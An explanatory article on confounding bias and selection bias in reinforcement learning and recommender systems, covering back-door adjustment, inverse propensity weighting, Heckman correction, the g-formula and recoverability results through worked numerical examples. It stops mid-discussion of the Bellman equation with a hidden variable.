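# Confounding bias and selection bias in reinforcement learning and recommender systems

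## How a common cause or a selected sample produces correlation without causation

Confounding bias and selection bias can both lead people to draw a false causal conclusion from a real correlation. Confounding arises when a common cause affects two variables. Ice cream sales and violent crime in a city are correlated because hot days increase both, so closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime. Selection bias arises when two variables both affect which cases enter the data. Talent and beauty may be unrelated in the general population, but among famous actors, the less attractive tend to be more talented because people with neither quality seldom become famous. Both examples appear in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* by Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), a review of work on recommender systems, the software that picks which films, songs or products a person sees.

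Correlations like these are useful for prediction. A police department could use afternoon ice cream sales to forecast crime that night. But they can mislead someone who changes one variable and expects the other to change with it. A spurious correlation, as the term is used here, is a statistical association between two variables that would not persist if someone intervened to change one of them. Any program that learns to make decisions from records can pick up a spurious correlation, because making a decision means changing a variable that was only observed in the records.

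### Decisions and the logs they leave

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with programs (agents) that learn to act from the consequences of actions. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and takes an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves on to a new state. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

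G_t = R_t + γ R_{t+1} + γ² R_{t+2} + …

Chance affects both the actions and the environment, so the return varies between runs, and most methods work with average returns. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. A problem with only one decision per case is called a bandit problem. The examples below are all bandit problems, which are enough to show both biases.

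The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions and explains why the source of the data matters. An agent that tries actions itself observes their effects, while one that reuses old records observes what happened when somebody else acted, for reasons the records may not include. The policy that chose the recorded actions, such as a physician's habits or last year's software, is called the behaviour policy or logging policy. Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy on a fixed log of such records, without new trials. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would perform.

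Luo and colleagues describe a recommender system in these terms, as a policy that recommends items based on context. The context includes the features of the user and the items and the time of day, the action is to recommend an item, and the reward is a click, a purchase or revenue. The log records what the old recommender showed and what users did next. Testing a new recommender on live users gives the best comparison but is expensive, so the common practice is to estimate the new policy's average reward from the old policy's log.

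### Seeing an action and taking it

P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where action a happened, while P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if someone set the action to a in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory around this distinction. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines the second probability by altering a model in which each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. The operation do(a) replaces the action's equation with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Ordinary probability theory can't express this operation, because a joint distribution doesn't specify how it would change if outside conditions changed.

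Confounding can make the worse of two treatments look better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, whose patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. If Δ is 0.1, giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40 percent of patients, while giving everyone treatment 1 would cure only 30 percent. But in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent of those on treatment 1 do. An agent that cannot see ages and chooses the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate will therefore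 choose the worse one.

Deploying a policy is an intervention that replaces the previous rule for choosing actions with π(a | s) and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. The reward a new policy earns therefore depends on P(y | s, do(a)), whereas the logged data follow P(y | s, a).

### The fork

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Three variables connected by two arrows can form a chain, A → B → C, in which A affects C through B; a fork, A ← B → C, in which B is a common cause, or confounder; or a collider, A → B ← C, in which B is a common effect.

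Deng and colleagues divide the spurious correlations of reinforcement learning into confounding bias, which comes from a fork whose common cause is unobserved, and selection bias, which comes from a collider on which the data are conditioned. They illustrate both with recommendation over several rounds. In the first case, showing an item is correlated with clicks at the neighbouring time step because the item's popularity influences both. In the second, a click can result from the user's preference or the item's popularity, so looking only at clicked items makes preference and popularity correlated. Their survey gives no numbers for either case, so the two worked examples below follow the same patterns with figures invented for easy arithmetic.

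Take a catalogue of 1,000 items, half of them popular. Yesterday the system showed each popular item with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Every item gets one chance at a click today. Users click a popular item with probability 0.3 and any other with probability 0.1, whether or not it appeared yesterday, so showing an item has no effect at all on later clicks. The expected counts are these:

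| | Shown yesterday | Of these, clicked today | Not shown yesterday | Of these, clicked today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| Other | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All items | 500 | 130 | 500 | 70 |

Today's click rate is 130/500 = 0.26 for items the system showed yesterday and 70/500 = 0.14 for the rest. None of this 0.12 difference is caused by showing. If the system had shown every item yesterday, or none, today's click rate would have been 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20 in both cases. The difference arises because 80 percent of the shown items are popular, compared with 20 percent of the rest. It disappears within each of the first two rows. For popular items, for example, the rate is 120/400 = 0.3 if shown and 30/100 = 0.3 if not.

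Setting the true effect to zero simplifies the example. On a real platform, yesterday's showing probably has some effect, and confounding then inflates the estimate of that effect, shrinks it or, as in the clinic example, reverses its sign.

### The collider

Suppose that a user's interest in an item and the item's prominence on the page are independent, each present with probability 0.5, and that the user clicks if at least one is present. The four combinations each have probability 1/4, and three of them lead to a click. Over all items, interest has probability 0.5 whether or not the item is prominent. Among clicked items, interest still has probability 0.5 when the item is prominent, but it has probability 1 when the item is not, because nothing else could have produced the click. Discarding the unclicked items therefore changes the correlation between interest and prominence from 0 to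 −0.5, even though neither affects the other.

A user who clicks on an obscure item is more likely to have wanted it than a user who clicks on a prominent one. Luo and colleagues make this point about conformity, the tendency to follow the crowd, arguing that interaction with an unpopular item is better evidence of taste than interaction with a popular one. But although low prominence is correlated with high interest in the clicked data, making an item less prominent will not increase anyone's interest in it.

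Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 paper. In Pearl's minimal example, two independent coin flips become dependent once we learn that at least one came up tails. The effect is the same whether the analyst drops unclicked items, splits the data by clicks or controls for clicks in a regression, because all three condition on clicks, the collider.

Partial selection reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Suppose the log keeps every clicked item and a random half of the unclicked ones. Among prominent items in the log, the probability of interest is still 0.5. Among the others, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.67, compared with 1 under full selection.

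Selecting on a collider can make its causes correlate, but it does not always do so. Two independent causes, such as interest and prominence, remain independent in the selected sample if the chance of entering the data is a product of one factor for each cause. Suppose interest is present for half of all items, and an item is clicked with probability 0.1 if it has neither quality, 0.2 if it has one, and 0.4 if it has both. Each quality then doubles the chance of a click. Among clicked items, the probability of interest is 2/3 whether or not the item is prominent, so the two are uncorrelated. The clicked sample still overstates how common interest is (2/3 instead of 1/2), and some writers use "selection bias" for any such unrepresentative sample.

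### Which variables to hold fixed

Holding popularity fixed removed a false association in the first example, but holding clicks fixed created one in the second, so controlling for every recorded variable cannot be the right rule. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives a rule that works on graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z. Otherwise the path is open and can carry association. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z.

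A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for an action and an outcome if no member of Z is downstream of the action and Z blocks every path between the two that has an arrow pointing into the action. These "back-door" paths carry association that the action does not cause. The forward paths, through which the action affects the outcome, stay open.

One variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another. In a simplified version of a graph from Pearl's 2009 overview, with labels constructed for the purpose, a shop wants to know whether showing an item leads to clicks. The marketing budget affects both what the shop shows and the item's sales rank. Seasonal demand affects both the sales rank and clicks. The rank itself also affects clicks, since shoppers look at the bestseller list. Two back-door paths follow:

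- shown ← budget → rank → click
- shown ← budget → rank ← demand → click

Adjusting for rank alone closes the first path but opens the second, which had caused no bias until then. Adjusting for rank and budget closes both, as does adjusting for rank and demand. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) works through a graph with the same problem. Pearl urges great caution about conditioning on as many pre-treatment measurements as possible, a common habit in statistics, because some of them increase the bias.

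The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary for a valid adjustment set. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) gives a broader test that also accepts some sets containing variables downstream of the action. If a set fails this test, adjusting for it gives the wrong effect in some model with the same graph, so no test based on the graph alone can safely accept more sets.

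### Adjustment and weighting

When a set Z passes the back-door test, Pearl proves that the effect of the action follows from quantities in the log:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

The naive conditional probability has almost the same form:

P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a)

The naive and adjusted averages differ only in their weights. In the catalogue example, the naive average for shown items weights popular items by their share among shown items, 0.8, and comes to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. The adjusted average weights them by their share of the whole catalogue, 0.5, and comes to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. The adjusted average for items not shown is also 0.20, so adjustment removes the spurious effect.

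Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same number by another route. The propensity P(a | z) is the probability that the action was a, given z. Since P(y | a, z) P(z) equals P(a, y, z) / P(a | z), the adjustment formula becomes

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(a, y, z) / P(a | z)

In a sample, this means weighting the outcome of each case in which a occurred by 1/P(a | z), summing the weighted outcomes, and dividing by the total number of cases in the log. In the catalogue, shown popular items have propensity 0.8, so their 120 clicks count as 1.25 each, or 150 in total. Other shown items have propensity 0.2, so their 10 clicks count as 5 each, or 50 in total. That gives 200 clicks for 1,000 items, or 0.20 per item. Rare choices get large weights because each represents many similar cases in which the behaviour policy chose a different action.

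To evaluate a whole policy π from a log made by behaviour policy b, the weight becomes a ratio:

estimated reward of π = (1/n) Σ_i [π(a_i | s_i) / b(a_i | s_i)] y_i

Here the recorded state s plays the part of z, and n is the number of logged decisions.

Adjustment and weighting rest on the same assumptions, the strongest of which is that the log contains a sufficient Z. Luo and colleagues use the usual statistical name for this assumption, unconfoundedness, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of action is independent of how each case would have turned out under either action. No analysis of the log can test this assumption, and using propensities does not avoid it. Pearl insists, contrary to what he calls conventional wisdom, that propensity methods are just efficient estimators of the right-hand side of the adjustment formula, so they fail too if Z fails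 the back-door test.

The next assumption is positivity, meaning that every action under consideration had some chance of being taken in every kind of case. An analyst can check this one against the data, and the clinic fails it. Even if the hospital released the ages, adjusting for age, the confounder, would not be enough, because no patient below 0.8 ever received treatment 0. For four fifths of the population, the propensity of treatment 0 is zero and the log has no outcomes under it to average. If physicians had departed from their rule once in a hundred cases, an estimate would be possible but noisy, since each departure would count for a hundred patients.

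Both methods also require that the action in one case does not affect the outcomes of other cases. Recommender systems can violate this assumption because items compete for places on a page and users copy one another. Weighting also requires correct propensities. A platform knows these if it randomises its choices and records the probabilities. Otherwise, analysts have to estimate them with a model that may be wrong.

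Weighting can also correct for selection if every case had a known, positive chance of entering the data. In the log that kept half of the unclicked items, counting each unclicked item twice restores the probability of interest to 0.5 for both prominent and obscure items. Weighting can't correct the log of clicked items only, because it contains no unclicked items to weight. Ratings are also harder to correct, because the chance that a user rates a song can depend on the user's opinion of it, which isn't recorded if the user doesn't rate it.

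*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) extends back-door adjustment to data from a selected sample. Its criterion uses distributions conditional on selection, so applying an effect from the selected cases to the excluded ones would require further assumptions.

### Why a larger log does not help

More data reduce random error but not bias. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in click rates is roughly 0.12 ± 0.05 with 1,000 items in the catalogue and 0.12 ± 0.002 with a million. The true effect of showing an item is zero, so the larger log only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

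Different causal models can produce identical logs. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it uniquely. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that fit the graph and give the observed variables the same distribution but imply different effects. The catalogue example provides such a pair when the log leaves out popularity. In the first model, popularity drives both showing and clicks, and showing has no effect on clicks. In the second, popularity has no influence on clicks, the system shows half the items by coin toss, and showing raises the click rate by 0.12, from 0.14 to 0.26. Both models produce the same joint distribution of showings and clicks, so collecting more rows would not distinguish them.

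An analyst also cannot tell from the clicked log which population the items came from, even with a billion of them. The log contains interest with prominence, interest alone and prominence alone, in equal thirds. This would happen if interest and prominence were independent and each had probability 0.5. It would also happen if each of those three combinations had probability 0.3 and items with neither quality made up the remaining 0.1. In that second population, interest has probability 0.5 among prominent items and 0.75 among obscure ones, so the two variables are correlated before any selection.

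Pearl points out that a Bayesian prior over a statistical parameter tends to matter less as the sample grows, while a causal assumption still matters substantially at any sample size. Telling the two catalogues apart requires a different kind of data, such as a column for popularity or one day of showing items at random. For the log of clicked items, a count of the items nobody clicked would be enough to choose between the two populations.

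## How these biases differ between causal inference, reinforcement learning and recommendation

The terms "confounding" and "selection bias" mean different things in different fields. When doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, epidemiologists call the resulting bias "confounding by indication", while statisticians and economists may call it "selection bias". In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) note this inconsistency and propose defining the terms by the causal graph instead, which gives the fork and collider definitions used so far.

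### Medicine and economics

Epidemiologists usually study one pair of variables, a treatment and an outcome. Confounding means that the two share a cause. Hernán and colleagues define selection bias as the bias that comes from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, one of which is the treatment or a cause of it, and the other the outcome or a cause of it. In one of their examples, an HIV drug does nothing to prevent AIDS, but its side effects make some patients drop out of the study. Patients with badly damaged immune systems also drop out more often, and they are more likely to develop AIDS. Among the patients who stay, those on the drug tend to have healthier immune systems, because a patient with both side effects and severe illness would probably have left. The drug therefore appears to protect against AIDS. Randomising the drug doesn't prevent this bias, since patients drop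 out afterwards.

Whether a bias is called confounding or selection bias does not always affect the analysis. Suppose investigators study firefighters to learn whether physical activity prevents heart disease. A liking for exercise makes people more active and more likely to become firefighters, while their parents' social class affects both their choice of job and their risk of heart disease. Activity and heart disease have no common cause here, but the investigators still have to adjust for parental class, just as they would for a confounder. They wouldn't need to in a random sample of the population. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) offers a broader definition of selection bias, which covers every case that the collider definition covers and some others.

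Economists often have a particular model in mind, which James Heckman published in 1979. An outcome such as earnings follows a linear equation with a random error u. The outcome enters the data only if a second linear score, with its own error v, is above zero. If u and v are correlated, the people in the data have unusual values of u. When both errors are normal and v has variance 1, the average outcome in the data is

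E[y | x, z, selected] = xβ + ρσ λ(zγ)

xβ is the outcome the first equation predicts, zγ is the predictable part of the selection score, ρ is the correlation between the errors, and σ is the standard deviation of u. The function λ is the standard normal density divided by the cumulative probability. If earnings average 30,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, half of people report them, and ρ is 0.5, the people who report earn about 34,000 on average.

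Heckman's two-step method estimates the selection score, then adds λ to the earnings regression as an extra variable. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) note in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that the method depends on linearity and normality. Zhang and Chen (2025) apply a related idea to recommendation in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*. Their model allows hidden influences to be correlated and assumes they are normally distributed.

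### Any two variables

Deng and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning, spurious correlations can arise between any two variables, not just between a treatment and an outcome. This matters most for agents that plan several steps ahead, since they need to predict how one part of the state will respond when another changes.

Suppose a delivery robot works day and night. At night the streets are dark and nearly empty, and the hour causes both. If the robot's predictive model treats darkness as the cause of the empty streets, it will predict more cars whenever the robot switches on its headlamps. A planner that avoids traffic would then leave the headlamps off. Brightness and traffic are both features of the state, and the error would harm the robot's planning even if it could perfectly estimate the immediate reward from each action.

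Deng and colleagues use "selection bias" in two senses. Their causal graph shows a collider, but when discussing particular methods they describe samples that don't represent the target population. These senses cover different cases because a sample can be unrepresentative without making any two causes correlate, as in the example where each quality doubled the probability of a click. They consider selection bias relatively underexplored in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually train and test agents in the same environment.

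### One name for several graphs

In recommendation, "selection bias" usually means that ratings are missing not at random: the chance that a rating is recorded depends on what the rating is or would have been. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) uses this definition and separates selection bias from exposure bias (users can only react to items they see), position bias (items at the top get more attention) and conformity bias. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, give the example of meat-lovers, who are more likely than vegetarians to review steakhouses.

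At least three graphs fit this description:

- opinion → rating recorded
- opinion ← taste → rating recorded
- both of these together

A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Half the users of a film site are sports fans. Fans would like a certain sports documentary with probability 0.8 and other users with probability 0.2, so half of all users would like it. In one case, whether users rate the film depends only on whether they are fans. Fans rate it with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.1. In the other case, it depends only on whether they like the film. Users who like it rate it with probability 0.42 and users who don't with probability 0.18. In both cases, 30 percent of users rate the film and 70 percent of the ratings are favourable.

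| Share who like the film | All users | Raters, if taste drives ratings | Raters, if opinion drives ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Others | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Both groups, unadjusted | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both groups, adjusted for taste | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The last row gives equal weight to the fans' and the others' figures, to match the population. This adjustment gives the right answer when taste is the only link between opinion and whether someone rates, but it removes less than a third of the error when opinion directly affects who rates.

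Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl explain that opinion is a collider in the graph with a single arrow from opinion to rating, although the graph seems to contain none. Opinion is a common effect of taste and of everything else that influences it, such as mood or the friend who came along. Keeping only rated films conditions on rating, which is an effect of that collider. Among users with no interest in sport, those who rated the documentary are therefore more likely than most to have had some other reason to enjoy it.

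Researchers assume different causal graphs. Agarwal and colleagues assume that hidden tastes, which they call latent confounders, account for any link between users' opinions and which ratings exist. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, and note that many earlier papers don't distinguish it from the easier case, in which recorded features explain which ratings are missing.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems*, ask researchers to first distinguish confounding bias from selection bias. They define confounding bias in the usual way, and selection bias as a sample whose distribution differs from the target population's. But when they analyse missing ratings, they define the treatment as whether a rating is recorded. If hidden tastes affect both the rating and whether it is recorded, both definitions apply to the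 same gap in the data.

Their paper also claims that recommending items at random reduces selection bias, and that randomising the treatment cannot remove it. These claims seem to conflict, but both can hold because the system selects what to show and the user then selects what to rate. Random recommendations remove only the system's part of the bias.

Other papers make the distinction between the two terms even less clear. *PUID* (2026) describes a selection mechanism that introduces "confounding bias" by over-recommending popular items, and calls the result selection bias. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) represents selection bias as an arrow from exposure to preference, because it treats the items a system showed as also being evidence of what the user likes.

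The type of bias can depend on what the analyst wants to know. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (Sato, Takemori and colleagues, 2020) draws one graph for missing feedback and another for the effect of recommending. In the second, the log contains an outcome for every user and item, because people can buy items that were not recommended to them. But the old recommender favoured items that users already wanted, so a comparison of recommended and unrecommended items is confounded in the epidemiologist's sense, and purchases that would have happened anyway are counted as effects of the recommendation.

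### When an estimate drives a decision

An epidemiologist rarely knows exactly why each patient received a treatment, whereas a company that runs a recommender can know why each item was shown, because its own software chose it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that this knowledge should in principle make unobserved confounding impossible, but that it still occurs when engineers train on the log without a feature that the old system used. The company also does not know the probability that a user will rate a film, because the user makes that choice.

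A decision system's choices also shape its later training data, so an error in its estimates changes which errors it can later detect. If a recommender overrates an item, it will show the item often and collect evidence that the estimate is too high, but it may show an underrated item too rarely to collect enough evidence to correct the estimate. Some systems therefore make a small share of their choices at random.

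A policy can also be right when the estimates behind it are wrong, because only the ranking of the actions matters. Suppose the estimated value of each action in state s is off by the same amount b(s):

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b(s)

When bias raises every action's estimated value Q̂ by the same amount, the action with the highest Q̂ also has the highest true value Q. Suppose three articles have true click rates of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, and bias in the log raises each estimate by 0.04, to 0.14, 0.12 and 0.09. The site still shows the first article and loses no clicks. A smaller error of 0.03 on the second article alone would raise its estimate to 0.11. The site would then show that article and lose an average of 0.02 clicks per visitor.

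Unequal errors can be harmless if they leave the groups in the right order. In the documentary example with ratings driven by opinion, both groups' figures are too high, and by different amounts, but fans still come out ahead of others, 0.90 to 0.37. The order holds whenever everyone who likes the film has the same probability of rating it and everyone who dislikes it shares another, whichever probability is higher. The order is all a site needs to decide which group should see the film, though a medical study would also need the sizes.

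There are two important exceptions. If showing any article costs the site as much as 0.12 clicks are worth, a site relying on the inflated estimate of 0.14 would show the first article, when at the true rate of 0.10 it should leave the space blank. Also, when decisions are made in sequence, the error b(s) may differ between states. Overestimating the value of one state makes every earlier action that leads there look better than it is.

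### Treatment-confounder feedback

Repeated decisions also create a problem that ordinary adjustment cannot solve, which epidemiologists call treatment-confounder feedback. In an HIV example from Hernán and colleagues, doctors are more likely to treat patients whose count of CD4 immune cells is low, and treatment raises the count. Hidden damage to the immune system affects both the count and the patient's later health. An analyst has to adjust for the count to estimate the effect of later treatment, but the same adjustment distorts the estimate for earlier treatment. The epidemiologist James Robins developed much of the theory.

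A small example with two actions isolates the problem. The first action A1 and a hidden trait U are fair coin flips. A middle state L equals 1 if A1 or U is 1, and otherwise 0. The second action A2 is 1 with probability 0.8 if L is 1, and with probability 0.2 if L is 0. The outcome Y simply equals U, so neither action has any effect, and the average outcome is 0.5 whatever anyone does. The four combinations of A1 and U are equally common:

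| A1 | U (hidden) | L | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without adjustment, the second action appears to improve the outcome, which averages 0.62 (0.40/0.65) when A2 is 1 and 0.29 (0.10/0.35) otherwise. This difference arises because L affects A2 and shares the cause U with the outcome. With L held at 1, the outcome averages 2/3 for both values of A2.

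But L, which is a confounder for the second action, is a collider for the first, so holding it at 1 biases the comparison for the first action, which was correct before. A case that reached L = 1 without the first action must have the trait. Among cases where L is 1, the outcome therefore averages 1 if A1 is 0 and 0.5 if A1 is 1, which makes A1 look harmful.

Robins's g-formula, from 1986, solves this by weighting each value of L by how often it follows the chosen first action:

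E[Y | do(a1, a2)] = Σ_l E[Y | a1, l, a2] P(l | a1)

If A1 is 1, L is always 1 and the average outcome is 0.5. If A1 is 0, L is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the outcome equals L, so the average is again 0.5. Ordinary adjustment would instead weight the outcomes by the overall frequencies of L. This would give 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 when A1 is 0, and would be undefined when A1 is 1, because L is then never 0.

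Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, reach such answers by inverse propensity weighting instead. They weight each case by the inverse of the propensity of both actions together, P(a1) P(a2 | l). Of 1,000 cases, 250 have A1 = 0 and the trait, and 200 of these receive A2 = 1, with a weight of 2.5 each. Another 250 have A1 = 0 and no trait, and 50 of these receive A2 = 1, with a weight of 10 each. Each group then counts as 500 cases, so the weighted average outcome is 0.5.

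Many reinforcement learning algorithms already average over the next state given the action taken, as the g-formula does, but their estimates will still be wrong if the state leaves out relevant history. An agent whose state at the second decision is L alone would value L = 1 at 2/3 and L = 0 at 0. Since A1 = 1 always leads to L = 1, and A1 = 0 does so only half the time, the agent would value A1 = 1 at 2/3 and A1 = 0 at 1/3. A1 has no effect on the outcome, yet setting it to 1 now looks helpful, whereas holding L fixed made it look harmful. Including A1 in the state at the second decision restores the correct value of 0.5 for both actions.

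### Noise, hidden states and distribution shift

Random error, which a larger log reduces, is one of several other problems that can look like these biases. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) calls this error "sampling bias" and reserves "selection bias" for differences that remain in a larger log.

Partial observability means that the agent cannot observe everything relevant about the current state. This limits how well any policy can perform, but it does not by itself bias the estimates. If the physicians in the clinic example had chosen treatments by coin toss, an agent that could not observe ages would have found recovery rates of 40 and 30 percent and picked the better treatment. Confounding arose because the physicians could see the ages and acted on them. Merkov and colleagues show that a recommender can likewise safely leave out a feature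 that affects clicks if the system that made the log did not use it either.

Distribution shift means the cases an agent meets later differ from those it learned from. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) distinguishes this from confounding. If the recorded features include every common cause of exposure and opinion, biased exposure changes only which kinds of users and items appear in the log. If a common cause is unrecorded, opinions also differ between exposed and unexposed cases that have the same recorded features.

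The documentary whose ratings depend on taste fits both descriptions. Fans are half of all users but five sixths of the raters. If the site records who is a fan, each group's approval rate is right and only the mix of groups needs correcting. If it doesn't, the 70 percent approval is wrong for the population and can't be corrected from the log. Confounding can also mislead when the population stays the same. Even if the clinic's next patients had the same spread of ages as its last ones, the agent would still choose the worse treatment.

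### What selected data can still reveal

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl worked out when an analyst can recover a population quantity from a selected sample. They added a variable S to the causal graph, equal to 1 for cases that enter the data. A probability P(y | x) is recoverable if all models that fit the graph and give the same distribution for the selected data also give the same P(y | x). They proved that this holds if and only if the graph implies that Y is independent of S given X. An analyst can therefore recover P(y | x) when selection depends only on x, but not when it depends on y, however large the sample.

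Their proof for the simplest bad case uses two models. In the first, y is a fair coin flip, and a case enters the data with probability α if y is 1 and β if y is 0. The share of ones in the data is then α/(α + β). In the second, selection is independent of y, and the population already has that share of ones, so both models produce the same distribution of data. With α = 0.42 and β = 0.18, the share is 0.7, as in the documentary example with ratings driven by opinion. A film that 70 percent of users like would get the same proportion of favourable ratings if raters were drawn at random.

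The odds ratio is one measure that selection on the outcome does not change. The odds of liking the film are 4 to 1 for fans and 1 to 4 for others, a ratio of 16. Among raters, the odds are about 9.3 to 1 and 0.58 to 1, and the ratio is still 16.

Outside data can help with the rest. If some set of variables C, together with X, separates the outcome from selection, and the analyst knows how C is distributed in the whole population for each x, then

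P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

When taste drives the ratings, a survey of how many users are sports fans would be enough, and the formula gives the 0.50 in the table. The formula does not apply when opinion drives the ratings, because knowing who is a fan does not separate opinion from selection.

A similar result covers the effects of actions. If a set Z satisfies a version of the back-door criterion, separates the outcome from selection given the action, and has a known distribution in the population, then

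P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) P(z)

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the population. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the paper gives a graph that fails them where the effect is still recoverable.

Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, treat confounding and selection together. For graphs with no hidden variables, they show that the effect of an action is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if selection is not downstream of the outcome, or of any variable that affects the outcome by a route that avoids the action. The effect can therefore be unrecoverable even when selection depends only on the action. Suppose age affects both treatment and recovery, and a hospital's records are more complete for one treatment than for the other, with nothing else affecting which patients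 are recorded. P(y | x) is then recoverable, but the effect of the treatment is not, because the records no longer show how ages are distributed in the population, which a census would supply.

These impossibility results apply when the analyst does not know the selection probabilities. If the film site knew that users who like the film rate it with probability 0.42 and users who dislike it do so with probability 0.18, it could divide each group's share of the ratings by that group's probability. Both 0.70/0.42 and 0.30/0.18 are about 1.67, so the two groups are the same size and half of all users like the film.

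## Learning from logged decisions made on information the learner cannot see

A log of decisions rarely contains everything the decision-maker knew. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note that clinicians rely on what they see and hear at the bedside, little of which enters the electronic record. They add that even automated systems in technology companies use features that their logs omit. If the missing information also affects the outcome, a policy learned from the log can be worse than the policy that produced it.

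### A clinic with hidden severity

In a constructed example, half of a clinic's patients have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form. The doctor can tell the two apart, but the records omit severity. The doctor treats 90 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of mild ones.

| | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
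| Mild cases | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Everyone, under one rule for all | – | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Rates in the log | – | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Treatment helps both groups, and treating everyone instead of no one would raise the recovery rate from 0.55 to 0.70. In the log, treatment appears to lower the recovery rate, because 90 percent of the treated patients are severe cases and 90 percent of the untreated ones are mild.

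As in the catalogue example, the recorded rate and the true one differ only in their weights. The recorded rate weights each value of the hidden variable u by P(u | a), its share among patients who received action a, while the true rate uses P(u), its share among all patients. Subtracting the true rate from the recorded one gives

gap = Σ_u P(y | a, u) [P(u | a) − P(u)]

Severity has only two values, so the gap reduces to a product:

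gap = [P(y | a, severe) − P(y | a, mild)] × [P(severe | a) − P(severe)]

For treatment, this is (0.5 − 0.9) × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.16, which lowers 0.70 to 0.54. For no treatment, it is (0.3 − 0.8) × (0.1 − 0.5) = +0.20, which raises 0.55 to 0.75. The gap would be zero if severity had no effect on recovery, or if the doctor had ignored severity when choosing.

An agent trained on this log would stop treating patients, expecting 75 percent of them to recover. Only 55 percent would. The doctor's selective treatment achieves 64.5 percent, so the clinic would be better off keeping the doctor's rule, and better still treating everyone. (An agent could also copy the doctor without estimating any values, which causes problems of its own.)

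This problem occurs in hospital data. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of patients who move to comfort care, after which staff withdraw treatment. If the records omit the clinical context, a learned policy may reproduce the withdrawals and make unsafe recommendations.

### Errors in rewards and in next states

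When decisions come in sequence, a hidden variable can distort the estimate of what an action earns and also the estimate of where it leads. The Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning algorithms rest, adds these two parts together:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R | s, do(a)] + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, do(a)) V^π(s')

Here s' is the next state. Suppose a hidden variable u affects both the reward and the next state. The correct terms average over u as it occurs in state s:

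E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

P(s' | s, do(a)) = Σ_u P(s' | s, a, u) P(u | s)

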